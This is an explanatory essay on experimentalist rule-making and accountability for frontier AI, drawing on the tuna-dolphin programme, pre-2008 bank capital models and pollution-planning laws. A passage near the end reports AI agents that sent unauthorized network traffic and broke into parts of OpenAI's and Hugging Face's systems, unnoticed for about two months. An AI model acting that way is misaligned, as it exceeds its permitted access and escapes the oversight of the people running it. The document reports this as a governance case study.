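# Accountability under experimentalist and iterative rule-making for frontier AI

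## Experimentalist rule-making and accountability: the basic ideas

Experimentalist governance is a method of making public rules for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. The rule-maker sets provisional goals, lets those it regulates choose how to meet them, compares the results they report, and revises both the goals and the means. Legal scholars and political scientists have developed the idea since the 1990s, drawing on fields such as nuclear safety, child protection and European Union law. Several governments now apply rules with some of these features to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them.

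Iterative rule-making is a broader term than experimentalist rule-making and covers any arrangement in which people expect a rule to change at intervals or after set events. A statute with a five-year review clause is iterative, but it is experimentalist only if the review draws on a comparison of what different firms or authorities tried in the meantime. Both kinds of rule-making complicate accountability, because when a rule changes, it is harder to say who wrote it and what counts as breaking it.

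### Why fixed rules fit frontier AI badly

A fixed rule works well when the rule-maker knows what to ask for. A building code can specify the width of a fire exit because long experience has shown how width affects how fast a crowd gets out. Regulators of frontier AI have no such experience. To stop models from helping amateurs make a biological weapon, for example, they would have to decide which test reveals that ability, what score is too high, and which safeguard (training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, or vetting its users) holds up against a determined person. Specialists disagree about all of this, and an answer that suits one generation of models may not suit the next, which can arrive within months.

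Developers have most of the relevant knowledge. They have the model before anyone else does, they run the first tests, and they see how customers use it after release. A regulator who writes detailed rules without their help will probably require the wrong things, but one who relies on them may simply adopt whatever they suggest.

According to *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017), an older school of American legal thought assumed that firms understood the problems and the likely solutions, and that officials lacked only the firms' information. The paper is concerned instead with uncertainty, where neither side can define the problem or its solution in advance. Regulators of frontier AI face both situations. A duty to report would bring out a worrying test result that a developer has kept to itself, but not a dangerous ability that the developer has not found, so the rule must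 also prompt a search for such abilities.

The obvious alternative is vaguer law. A rule like "take reasonable care" will never go out of date, but the developer is the first to decide what care is reasonable. *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998), the founding article of the school, argued that national affairs are too complex and volatile for precise commands to settle most later cases, while general commands invite self-interested interpretation. It proposed letting regulated parties try the solutions they prefer in exchange for information about how those solutions worked. The agency would use that information to set and enforce standards based on the best practice it has seen.

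The theory predates frontier AI, so applying it there is an inference. In *Learning from Difference*, the working-paper version of a 2008 article on the European Union, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) name two conditions under which experimentalism becomes possible. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning that policy makers recognize they do not know how to achieve their declared goals. The second is a distribution of power in which no single actor can impose a solution without taking account of the others. The first condition clearly holds for frontier AI. The second is less clear, since a government that is worried enough can forbid a release. The theory also relies heavily on peers, and it fits frontier AI awkwardly because Sabel and Zeitlin mostly describe national administrations comparing experiences, whereas frontier AI has a handful of companies in fierce competition.

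### The cycle, step by step

The most compact definition comes from Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*. They describe a "central" unit and a set of "local" ones. In AI regulation the centre would usually be an agency and the local units the developers. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The centre and the local units, together with outsiders who have a stake in the matter, set broad goals and provisional measures for judging progress towards them.
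2. The local units receive wide discretion to pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In exchange, they report regularly on their performance and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of units that chose other means.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures in response to the review. Then the cycle starts again.

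De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, add a stage before these, in which people who share a sense of a common problem discuss it. They do not count an arrangement as experimentalist if it lacks any of the elements. They also note that the participants broadly know what outcome they want but lack a reliable way to achieve it.

Local units have limited discretion in the second step. Sabel and Simon describe "rolling" rules, which people may depart from when following them would defeat their purpose. Anyone who departs from a rule must signal it, which triggers a review. If the reviewers accept the departure, they rewrite the rule for everyone. Where the local units are firms, each writes its own safety plan, and the regulator checks the plan and monitors how the firm responds to near misses. The regulator may later make features of the more successful plans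 compulsory, but it usually lets firms substitute measures they can show are equally effective.

The third step matters most. Sabel and Simon expect each local unit to explain its efforts to peers and superiors, show that it considered alternatives, and demonstrate either progress or a plausible change of course. They trace the attitude behind this to the American philosopher John Dewey, who wanted people to treat policies as "working hypotheses" and revise them in light of their observed consequences.

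Sabel and Zeitlin define the elements as functions, which quite different kinds of institution can perform. An institution's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is experimentalist. A regulatory sandbox (a supervised, time-limited trial of a product, sometimes under relaxed rules) is experimentalist only if somebody compares the trials and changes the rules as a result.

### Diagnostic monitoring and the penalty default

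Diagnostic monitoring is the first of two devices that keep the cycle from stalling. Noonan, Sabel and Simon (2008) use the term in *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* for reviews of child protection work in Alabama and Utah. A diagnostic reviewer checks whether people followed the rule, as an ordinary inspector would, but also asks why a practice or a rule is failing and how to correct it, so checking compliance is also an occasion to reconsider the rule.

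The method resembles the investigation of a near miss in aviation or an unexpected death in a hospital. Investigators assume that the immediate cause is unlikely to be the underlying one, and they look for a flaw in the design of the whole system. This requires measuring compliance separately from progress toward the goal. When a firm complies perfectly and still gets bad results, the fault may lie in the rule.

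Diagnosing problems depends on candid reporting, which is easily undermined. Sabel and Simon concede that managers can use the same reporting system to squeeze more effort out of people, and that people learn to manipulate a measure, as teachers do when they teach to the test. An AI developer that expects a fine for every alarming test result has a good reason to make its tests less demanding, but it has little reason to report at all if the regulator never punishes anyone.

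The penalty default, a harsh fallback rule that applies if the parties do not cooperate, is meant to solve that second problem. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in contract law in 1989. In their example, which Sabel and Zeitlin retell, the law makes a seller liable only for foreseeable losses, so a buyer with something unusual at stake has a reason to say so before signing. Without the rule, the buyer would have kept that information back.

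In regulation, the standard example is the US Endangered Species Act. The Act forbids building that would damage the habitat of a listed species, except for projects with an adequate conservation plan. A key test of adequacy is whether the affected parties approve of the plan. The ban is meant to make builders negotiate, so nobody has to believe that a total ban on building is the best result. Sabel and Zeitlin find a looser version in European electricity regulation, where the European Commission periodically threatened to use its competition powers against parties who obstructed a joint forum on the rules.

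An equivalent for frontier AI might be a ban on releasing a model until the government has tested it. The threat of a ban works only if developers would rather cooperate than face it and believe that the government would impose it. A government that counts on its AI companies for growth or military advantage may find it hard to convince them that it would.

Experimentalism is not the same as voluntary regulation. Sabel and Simon say that firms can face exclusion from valuable markets, or criminal sentences, for withholding required information, falsifying reports or persistently failing to correct violations. Most of these are procedural failures, and a regime that severely punishes a false report may still do little about an honest report of a bad outcome.

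### Accountability when the rule keeps changing

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation with two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and why, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and consequences may follow for the actor. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, where "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour, and an observer can check whether it is met. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body. It need not be the actor's boss, and it need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes a failure and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but they must be possible.

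This definition excludes transparency and participation, which are both commonly mistaken for accountability. A developer that posts its safety policy on its website gives potential forums information they can use, but nobody in particular has the job of questioning it. Participation is excluded because Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors answer for what they have done. Consulting companies and campaigners before writing a rule may make the rule better or more legitimate, but it doesn't hold anyone to account.

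In a representative democracy these relations form a chain. Voters judge the legislature, the legislature judges the agency, and the agency judges the firm. Economists call each link a principal-agent relation, in which a principal gives instructions and an agent carries them out. The chain depends on somebody at the top being able to state the goal precisely enough to recognize whether the people below have met it. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this condition fails when people have to learn what problem they are solving while solving it. The agency cannot measure performance against the rule if the performance will change the rule. *Experimentalist governance*, a later handbook chapter (Sabel and Zeitlin 2012), presents this as a general condition of a more volatile world, where participants discover precise goals and methods as they go.

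Sabel and Zeitlin propose dynamic accountability instead. It judges an actor by whether it can justify its choices, in light of what others have tried, to peers who know enough to spot a bad explanation, rather than by whether it obeyed a fixed rule. They take the core of this from a 2003 study of EU administration by Nicolaides and colleagues, who wanted agents to have real discretion but also to show how they had weighed their effects on others, explain their decisions, and face judicial challenge and preferably periodic peer review.

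Dynamic accountability meets two parts of Bovens's definition, the obligation to explain and a forum, but is weak on the third, consequences. Sabel and Zeitlin admit that peer review on its own can be "ineffective, indeed unworkable", since participants may take part only for show or make their figures look better than they are. The penalty default is supposed to supply the consequences. Dynamic accountability therefore counts as accountability in the strict sense only where somebody holds a credible fallback, and scholars dispute how often earlier regimes had one.

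What an actor answers for is a separate question from whom it ultimately answers to. Procedural accountability means answering for whether required steps took place, such as consulting, documenting, testing and reporting. Substantive accountability means answering for results, such as whether risk fell. Substantive accountability is harder to apply to frontier AI than to food poisoning, for example, because the worst harms from AI are rare or have never happened. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, so regulators rely on test scores and near misses instead.

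Democratic accountability is the ability of voters and their elected representatives to learn who made a rule, contest it and change it. The experimentalists Sabel and Zeitlin argue that when officials must publicly justify their choices by comparison with the choices others made, opponents and newcomers get better material for a challenge. They call this "democratizing destabilization" and say that it does not automatically produce democratic outcomes. The effect depends on the justification being public, because outsiders have nothing to compare if developers' reports to the regulator are confidential.

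### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a law tells a regulator to keep frontier models from giving serious help to people who break into computer networks. After meeting with developers and outside specialists, the regulator issues a provisional rule. Before release, each developer must test its model on 100 break-in exercises in an isolated practice network. If the model completes more than 20, the developer must add safeguards that bring the number down to 20 or fewer. Each developer decides how to run the exercises and which safeguards to use. It reports its method and scores, and six months after release it reports the cases of misuse it has found. If a developer fails to report, the penalty default is that it must wait to release its model until the regulator's own staff have tested it, which can take half a year.

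Three developers with roughly equal numbers of users send in their reports:

| Developer | How it tested | Exercises completed, before safeguards | Exercises completed, after safeguards | Misuse cases found in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | One attempt per exercise, no extra software | 12 | No safeguards added | 9 |
| Birch | Ten attempts per exercise, with hacking software | 41 | 14 | 2 |
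| Cedar | As Birch, and paid outsiders to attack its safeguards | 38 | 11 | 1 |

All three complied, so an inspector looking only for breaches would close the file. A diagnostic reviewer would ask why the model with the lowest score has the most misuse. The regulator asks Alder to repeat the exercises with ten attempts and the same software that Birch used, and this time the model completes 44. Alder's model was at least as capable as the others but had been given a weaker test. The underlying fault lies in the rule, which set a pass mark but didn't specify how hard a developer had to try.

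At the peer review, Alder argues that ordinary users do not have hacking software. Birch replies that both of its misuse cases involved people who did. Cedar reports that its outside attackers got past its first filter in two days, which the exercises alone would not have revealed. The regulator then rewrites the rule to require at least ten attempts with hacking software, make every developer pay outsiders to attack its safeguards, and add a measure of how long the attackers take. Developers can still choose their own safeguards. The regulator gives the misuse figures limited weight because a developer that searches harder for misuse will find more of it, and Cedar's single case could reflect good safeguards or a lazy search. The new rule runs for a year, by which time developers may have learned to train their models for these particular exercises.

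Any step could go wrong, but democratic accountability is most at risk in the first. The legislature used the phrase "serious help", and the number 20 was chosen at a meeting. If a developer's employee suggested it and the regulator published no reasons, a voter who thinks 20 is far too many cannot find out whom to blame or where to object.

The second step threatens substantive accountability. Alder used its discretion to run the weakest test the rule allowed, and its model had the most reported misuse. If compliance is a complete defence, nobody answers for those nine cases, because Alder followed the rule and the regulator can point out that the rule was only provisional.

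Procedural accountability can fail at the third step, when the reports come in. Alder might have run the exercises five times and submitted only the lowest score, and the regulator would not know unless it could inspect the records. Dynamic accountability can fail at this step too. If the companies claim trade secrecy and the regulator does not share the reports, Birch cannot see or challenge Alder's method. If the reports do circulate, rivals may withhold criticism of each other in the hope of the same treatment, or push for requirements that mainly burden a competitor.

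Revision raises the democratic problem again. Paying outsiders to attack a model costs far more than running 100 exercises, and the legislature never debated it. If the regulator can impose this requirement by posting a notice, elected representatives no longer control the decision. Revision can also shift everyone's attention from past conduct to the new rule. Dynamic accountability does offer a way to judge Alder, by asking whether it could justify a single attempt without software, given what other developers already knew. But criticizing Alder on that basis is easier than fining it, because legal systems are generally reluctant to punish people for doing what the rule at the time allowed.

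### Four questions to ask of any regime

Real regimes are messier than this one, and their official descriptions tend to focus on consultation and flexibility. Four questions help show how accountability works in them.

1. Who wrote the rule, and with what mandate? The people who chose the pass mark may be officials, experts or the companies themselves, and an elected body may or may not have authorized them to choose it.
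2. What information comes back, and who sees it? A report that only the regulator reads supports a different kind of accountability from one that goes to rival developers, to parliament or to the public.
3. Who can change the rule, and by what procedure? A revision that needs a vote is slower than one that needs a signature, but it leaves more people able to object.
4. Who can impose what consequence, for missed steps or for bad results? The two halves often have different answers. A regime may attach a heavy fine to a late report and nothing at all to a punctual report of serious harm.

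## What earlier regimes achieved, and the dispute over procedure and results

Regulators combined provisional goals, discretion and monitoring long before frontier AI, with mixed results. An international fishing programme helped cut dolphin deaths in tuna nets from about 132,000 in 1986 to fewer than 1,000 a year. Before 2008, financial supervisors gave large banks similar discretion and then faced the worst banking crisis in decades. Both cases bear on an old dispute about accountability. Critics of experimentalism say that when people answer mainly for following a procedure, everyone stops paying attention to the result. Its defenders reply that fixed rules and targets do no better when nobody yet knows what works.

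### Dolphins and the tuna fleet

In the eastern tropical Pacific, yellowfin tuna tend to swim beneath herds of dolphins. Around 1960, fishing crews began looking for dolphins at the surface and surrounding both dolphins and tuna with a large net. Many dolphins drowned before the crews could release them. The US National Marine Fisheries Service's *Report on the First Annual Meeting* put the toll before 1972 at up to 400,000 a year, and the *Report of the Scientific Research Program*, a later account of US research, estimated six million deaths since the fishery began. Both figures are rough. According to the National Research Council's *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (1992), only three of the several thousand fishing trips between 1959 and 1970 yielded even marginally usable data.

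*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) presents the regime for protecting dolphins from tuna fishing as a model of experimentalist governance. In 1972 the US Congress told the American tuna fleet to bring serious harm to dolphins close to zero, without knowing how crews would do it. It also banned imports of tuna from fleets that harmed more dolphins than US standards allowed. To reach foreign boats, US officials worked with the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which coastal states had founded in 1948 to manage tuna stocks. From 1976 the commission arranged for observers to sail with the boats, count dead dolphins and record how crews fished. Few foreign boats took part until Congress amended the law in 1984. Exporting countries then had to show that their rules were comparable to American ones, and the US fisheries service accepted participation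 in the observer programme as proof.

Observers' reports raised the estimate of dolphin deaths caused by non-US boats from 40,000 in 1985 to 112,000 in 1986, the first year of reliable observation. Observers also found that crews killed many more dolphins when they set their nets on unusually large herds, worked into the dark, fished over strong currents or used faulty gear. Simple equipment for letting dolphins out of the closing net greatly reduced deaths. The commission's staff interviewed crews about what worked and shared the answers in workshops. Monitoring was therefore used to learn why dolphins were dying as well as to detect breaches.

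Effective practices were already known, but according to De Burca and colleagues, crews took them up only after 1988, when Congress threatened to embargo tuna from any country whose programme did not closely match the American one. After a one-year grace period, a foreign fleet's dolphin kill rate could be at most 25 percent above the US rate. Attendance at the commission's seminars then rose sharply. The embargo was a credible penalty default because the United States was a large market and Congress had already legislated.

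In 1992 the governments concerned signed the La Jolla Agreement, which was officially non-binding, and in 1998 they replaced it with a treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP). AIDCP's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) describes how the rules work. The parties cap dolphin deaths for the whole fleet at 5,000 a year, keep 100 in reserve and divide the rest equally among the boats that apply. In 2024 that gave each of 119 boats a limit of 41 dolphins. A boat that uses up its limit must stop setting nets on dolphins. An observer sails on every trip by a boat that can carry more than 363 metric tons and prepares weekly reports of deaths for each dolphin population. Only captains on an approved list may fish this way, and to join it they must attend a seminar, have relevant experience and supply a letter of reference.

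| Year | Dolphin deaths | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 21,331 | International observer programme starts, with few boats taking part |
| 1986 | 132,169 | First year of reliable observation |
| 1989 | 98,451 | Year after Congress tightened the import rules |
| 1992 | 15,539 | Governments sign the La Jolla Agreement |
| 1993 | 3,601 | First full year under the agreement |
| 2024 | 859 | Observers on all trips by large boats |

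The agreement accounts for only part of the fall in dolphin deaths. Nearly nine tenths of the fall from the 1986 peak had happened by the end of 1992, so the import threat and the workshops probably did more than the boat limits. Much of the American fleet also moved to the western Pacific, and campaigners persuaded US canners to stop buying tuna from dolphin sets (a "set" is one casting of the net). Both changes would have lowered the toll even if no crew had become more careful. But crews clearly did become more careful. Boats still made 10,554 dolphin sets in 2024, and 96 percent of them killed no dolphins, compared with 38 percent in 1986. The early totals were estimated from samples rather than counted directly like the later ones, but their error is far too small to explain the difference.

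The consequences for individuals are milder than the import threat was for countries. A review panel examines possible breaches and refers them to the boat's own government, which decides what to do. AIDCP's *Report of the Meeting* (2025) describes an August 2025 session at which the panel referred two new cases, one of possible interference with an observer and one of a set that ended 46 minutes after sunset. Governments were still investigating three older cases, two of possible observer harassment and one of possible bribery. The published report names neither the boats nor the governments, so the public cannot tell which governments are being slow. In the preceding year, 23 captains had joined the approved list and none had been removed for a violation, though one captain returned after a suspension that had begun in 2016.

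The parties have also been slow to revise the rule. Deaths have stayed below 1,000 every year since 2011, but the cap is still 5,000. AIDCP's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026) reports 942 deaths in 2025. It also shows that each boat's limit rose from 41 dolphins in 2024 to 47 in 2026 because fewer boats now apply for a share of the cap. Separate limits for each dolphin population are a further check, but a programme that revised its goals in light of results would presumably have lowered the overall cap years ago. According to the AIDCP minutes, the parties met in October 2025 and set aside a proposal about the observer system as premature, partly because of its political implications.

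Deaths in nets are also only an indirect measure of the health of dolphin populations. American government biologists reported in *Study shows eastern tropical pacific ocean dolphin populations improving* (2008) that two badly depleted populations appeared to be growing, but the US government has not surveyed them since 2006. Scientists suspect that the chase separates calves from their mothers, which would kill some calves out of the observers' sight. The measure that everyone answers for may therefore miss part of the harm, even in this favourable case. The commission is studying the separation of calves with money from the fishing industry.

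### Banks' own models before 2008

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Regulators set a minimum, and banks usually want it lower because capital is expensive. Under an international standard of 1988, officials gave each type of loan a fixed risk weight. Basel II, the revised standard of 2004, let large banks calculate the weights with their own models if a supervisor approved the models. A bank with £100 billion of mortgages and a requirement of 8 percent would need £4 billion of capital at a fixed weight of 50 percent. If its own model supported a weight of 20 percent, it would need £1.6 billion.

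In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced a similar arrangement, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, for the parent companies of five large investment banks. Each firm's internal risk model largely determined how much capital the firm had to hold. *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty* (Ford, 2009) treats the programme as a case of principles-based regulation, in which the regulator states a broad duty and the firm decides how to meet it. Britain's Financial Services Authority was the best-known advocate of that approach. On paper, these schemes resembled the first half of the experimentalist cycle, up to the point where firms report to the regulator.

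The reports left out most of what turned out to matter. A typical model used price movements from the past few years to estimate the loss that a firm would exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Those years had been calm, so the estimates were low, and they did not show how far losses could exceed them on that one day. Each model also covered a single firm. A supervisor reading the reports one by one could not see that many firms held similar mortgage investments and would all try to sell at once, causing losses that none of the models accounted for.

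The case of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how little a supervisor could learn from an approved model. The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in 2008 that the Financial Services Authority had approved the bank's use of its own models in June 2007. The approval reduced the capital the bank had to hold, and in July the bank announced a dividend about 30 percent higher than the previous year's. By September it needed emergency help from the Bank of England, and customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The bank relied on borrowing from financial markets, but the models used to set its capital did not cover the risk that those markets would stop lending.

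Some important information did reach officials. The SEC's inspector general reported in September 2008 that the staff supervising the investment bank Bear Stearns had known how heavily it was concentrated in mortgage securities but had not made it cut back. Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital requirement when it collapsed in March 2008. A diagnostic reviewer would have treated the combination of compliance and growing danger as a warning.

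Nobody revised the rule because nothing in the system made anyone look for its faults. Supervisors did not run the firms' models on identical investments and compare the results. Profits were high and large failures were rare, so the approach seemed to work. Experimentalists rely on people having to give reasons to informed peers, but Ford argues that this fails when the main participants' interests are aligned, as they usually are in a market bubble. Banks, their investors and many of their overseers were all content with the models, so no one involved had a motive to object.

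The American programme also lacked a credible fallback. It was voluntary, and when the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed it in September 2008, he cited the firms' freedom to leave as a fundamental flaw. Varma's *Principles based securities regulation* quotes Ford's judgement that principles-based regulation needs more staff, money and expertise than governments had given it at Northern Rock or in the SEC programme. The model is partly meant to save regulators from writing detailed rules, so a finance ministry could easily make the mistake of assuming that it also saves money.

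People have drawn opposite lessons from this. The Canadian trade paper Investment Executive reported that the Financial Services Authority itself backed away from principles after the crisis. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, agreed that the approach had suffered badly but noted that detailed rules had not done much better. Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, argued against rushing back to detailed rules and named three conditions for principles to work: regulators need enough capacity, a way to deal with complexity (including some firm preventive rules at critical points), and enough independence and variety of outlook to doubt what the industry tells them.

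Ford says that financial regulation before 2008 was not truly experimentalist, and that gaps in the law, poor execution and too much faith in self-regulation caused most of the damage. That is fair, but it offers experimentalists only limited comfort. Governments readily gave firms discretion, which firms wanted, but found it much harder to adopt comparison and revision, which cost money and made enemies. A government regulating AI developers will be tempted to do the same.

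### What a duty to plan can achieve

Neither case isolates the effect of procedure, because many other factors also affected the results. A better test comes from American environmental law. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a number of states required factories that used toxic chemicals to study their production processes and write a plan for reducing pollution. The laws generally set no limit on emissions, and factories did not have to carry out their plans. If accountability for procedure is worthless, these laws should have had no effect.

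Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, tested this in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), which covered 14 states with planning laws and just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. Bennear followed the same plants over several years and compared changes in releases at plants that had to plan with those at plants in states without such a law. This comparison controls for fixed differences between plants, such as size or industry, and for national trends that affected all plants.

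Plants that had to plan cut their releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30 percent more than the others. They were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, and Bennear could not detect it after that. One plausible explanation is that managers found cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks or replacing a solvent, when they wrote the first plan and had fewer left to find later. Another is that they took the exercise seriously while it was new and then began copying the previous year's plan.

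The size of the effect is uncertain. States that cared enough to pass these laws may also have been pressing their factories in other ways. The data came from a national register of releases, which plants report themselves. Plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it, so some of the apparent reductions may come from plants that dropped just below the threshold. Bennear later found that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The register also records chemicals by weight, without adjusting for how poisonous each one is.

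Even with those doubts, the study is hard to reconcile with the view that procedure never affects results. Making people examine a problem can change what they do about it, at least for a while. The study also gives a reason to revise a planning rule on a schedule, because a duty that works in its third year may do nothing in its eighth.

### Does procedure displace results?

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, is the best-known account of how checking becomes ritual. Power wrote about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often cannot observe what people care about, such as whether a university teaches well, so they check the organization's system for controlling quality. The organization responds by producing documents that auditors can check. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from their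 real work, in which case the audit reveals little, or they may start doing whatever makes the paperwork look good. Scandals usually lead to demands for more audits.

De Burca and colleagues describe a regime that fits this account, although they do not count it as experimentalist. Each year, experts reviewed how member governments of the International Labour Organization kept its conventions on working conditions. By the mid-1990s, many people in the organization had concluded that the reviews did not work. The experts knew little about local conditions, and governments typically ignored their reports. An attempt at reform then failed because employers' associations and trade unions could veto changes and did not want to share their seats with outside groups.

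Experimentalists answer Power by arguing that comparison with peers exposes empty compliance. A lone inspector may accept well-presented policies, but someone who runs a similar organization will ask why the results are worse than their own. The tuna programme supports this. Every large boat carried someone who counted the same thing in the same way, so a captain could hardly claim to be careful while killing more dolphins than everyone else. The financial case shows what happens without a common measure. In 2013, the international committee behind Basel II ran an exercise that it could have run just as easily in 2005, before the crisis. It gave a group of large banks the same imaginary portfolios and asked each bank to calculate the capital required. For one portfolio, the highest answer was more than double the lowest.

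Peer comparison works when an outsider collects the figures and the peers have a reason to criticize one another. Fishing crews had that reason after 1988, because careless boats could bring an embargo on their country's whole fleet. Rival banks gained nothing by criticizing each other's models. AI developers have a motive to expose a competitor's weaknesses, but an equally strong motive to keep quiet about any they share.

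Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied a later stage, when a case reaches court. *Working Law* (2016) describes how companies responded to American laws against discrimination at work. Congress banned discrimination without saying exactly what an employer had to do. Companies created written policies, training courses and complaint offices, and lawyers and personnel managers spread these from firm to firm as good practice. Judges then began to treat having them as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether they did any good, so companies had in effect decided what the law required of them.

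Edelman and several colleagues found support for this in a 2011 study of federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999, in which judges increasingly deferred to such structures. In *The Renew Deal*, a sympathetic survey of flexible regulation, Lobel (2004) also noticed that courts and administrators increasingly accepted voluntary compliance as a defence in discrimination cases. The same could happen with frontier AI. If every large developer publishes a similar safety plan, a judge deciding what reasonable care means may simply look at those plans.

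Experimentalists reply that firms evade fixed rules too, and the history of banking supports them. Under the fixed weights of 1988, banks moved loans into separate legal entities or repackaged them so that they counted for less, and Ford describes how firms continued to use financial engineering to get around their supervisors. De Burca and colleagues add that people at the bottom of a hierarchy have a strong incentive to show that they are complying with a rule but little incentive to report that it does not work, so their superiors find out late.

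The reply shows that fixed rules do not prevent evasion, but it does not show that flexible ones are harder to evade. In the tuna case, the hardest part to evade was a fixed number. A boat with a limit of 41 dolphins and an observer on deck had little room for interpretation. The programme let crews choose their methods, apart from a few firm bans such as the one on fishing after dark, but was strict about the count. The judges in Edelman's study had no count they trusted, so they looked instead at whether the employer had a complaints office.

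David Super, a specialist in American welfare law, raised a different objection in *Laboratories of Destitution* (2008). Experimentalists assume that the people running a programme broadly share its goals, that those affected can take part, and that good information on results will be available. Super argued that none of these assumptions holds in antipoverty law. Many officials and voters would rather spend less on poor people than help them more effectively, and poor people have little power to insist on anything. Letting each state run its own experiment can then become a way to cut help without anyone openly deciding to do so.

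The 1996 welfare reform illustrates the danger. It gave states wide freedom to design their own programmes, and the federal government judged them largely by the share of recipients in work or work-related activities. A state also faced a lower target if its number of recipients had fallen, whether or not the families who left had found jobs. States reported to the federal government, which compared the reports, but a state could look successful by making benefits harder to claim.

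De Burca and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that experimentalism needs participants who agree on the basic problem but not on the solution, and they expect it to fail where there is too little agreement or too much. Their example of too much is the poverty-reduction plans that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund asked poor countries to write, where consultation became a formality because officials were already sure they knew the answer. De Burca and colleagues call such failures "pseudo-experimentalist" and warn against using them as evidence against the theory.

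That defence risks being circular, because its proponents could explain any failure by saying that the conditions did not hold. It is useful only if someone can tell beforehand whether they do. The tuna case suggests that full agreement on goals is not necessary. Some campaigners wanted a complete ban on dolphin sets, while the World Wildlife Fund, Greenpeace and others opposed one because the alternative methods killed large numbers of young tuna. The programme still went ahead, because almost everyone wanted fewer dolphins to die. De Burca and colleagues also propose that the issue must not be a matter of "high politics", such as the control of nuclear weapons, and this condition is more troubling for frontier AI. Governments that see AI as a contest for military and economic power may be unwilling to learn in public.

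The last of these objections is that this style of rule-making weakens parliaments. John Erik Fossum, a political scientist who studies the European Union, argued this in *Reflections on Experimentalist Governance* (2012). In the EU, officials, national regulators and invited experts do most of the comparing and revising. A parliament may approve the broad goal at the start, but unelected committees later make the decisions that affect people, and a member of parliament who wants to object may not find out about a new practice until it is established.

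De Burca and colleagues respond that experimentalism includes people left out of ordinary international bargaining, and that participants must keep justifying the rules to one another. They claim this advances self-government across borders, where no single electorate exists, but concede that it is not traditional representative democracy. Fossum's point still largely holds, because a campaign group with a seat on a panel is not answerable to voters as a parliament is.

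Both sides of the dispute can cite the tuna programme. Congress did more than any other body to make it work, by passing the 1972 law and then twice increasing the penalties for staying out. An elected legislature could impose this penalty default because it had kept its authority over the subject. Yet the La Jolla Agreement survived when Congress later banned imports of tuna from dolphin sets, because the Latin American fleets sold their catch elsewhere. Voters in the United States had got the law they wanted, but the governments and groups that ran the programme carried on without them. In banking, central bankers and supervisors negotiated Basel II among themselves over several years, and little was left to decide by the time legislatures dealt with it.

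### Why judging by results is not enough

If procedure is so easy to fake, regulators might do better to ignore it and hold firms responsible for results. Experimentalists answer that under uncertainty nobody can specify the right results in advance. This is only partly true of the cases above. Congress could state in 1972 that it wanted dolphin deaths close to zero, though nobody knew how to achieve that. Banking fits the argument better, since nobody could say how much capital would be enough. But Ford thinks that under uncertainty a blunt precaution is sometimes wiser than learning by doing, at least in the short term. A simple ceiling on borrowing would have protected banks from errors in models that nobody yet understood.

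A deeper problem with relying on results is that some harms are too rare to measure and too serious to wait for. Tuna boats made thousands of sets a year, so a bad practice soon showed up in the figures, but banking crises come decades apart. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, and a new safeguard halves that risk. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 percent without the safeguard (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 95 percent with it, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from a clean decade about whether the safeguard works. By the usual statistical standard, a regulator could not even rule out a yearly risk of 25 percent after ten clean years.

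Punishment after a disaster may be useless. A bankrupt firm cannot pay for a financial crisis, and a fine does not undo the release of a dangerous pathogen. Judging people by outcomes can also change their behaviour for the worse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, mention a surgeon who keeps death rates low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

Near misses come sooner than disasters, but they help only if someone recognizes them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026. Although OpenAI had full access to its own systems, it didn't learn how much the traffic mattered until an audit in July, about two months later. By then, agents had broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face.

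### A record without consequences

*Who Can Say No?* appeared in October 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast. In it, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who, inside and outside a company, can stop a dangerous decision. They want every consequential decision to have a named owner and a written record made before anyone acts on it. The record would show the evidence, who challenged the decision and whether the challenge changed anything.

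They state clearly that such a record provides answerability but not accountability. A company that documents its reasons can explain itself, but the name on the document serves no purpose unless a bad explanation can lead to correction, compensation, reform or punishment. Bovens's definition makes the same distinction between giving an account and facing consequences. This is also what went wrong at Bear Stearns, where officials had the information and the firm could account for its capital, yet no consequences followed.

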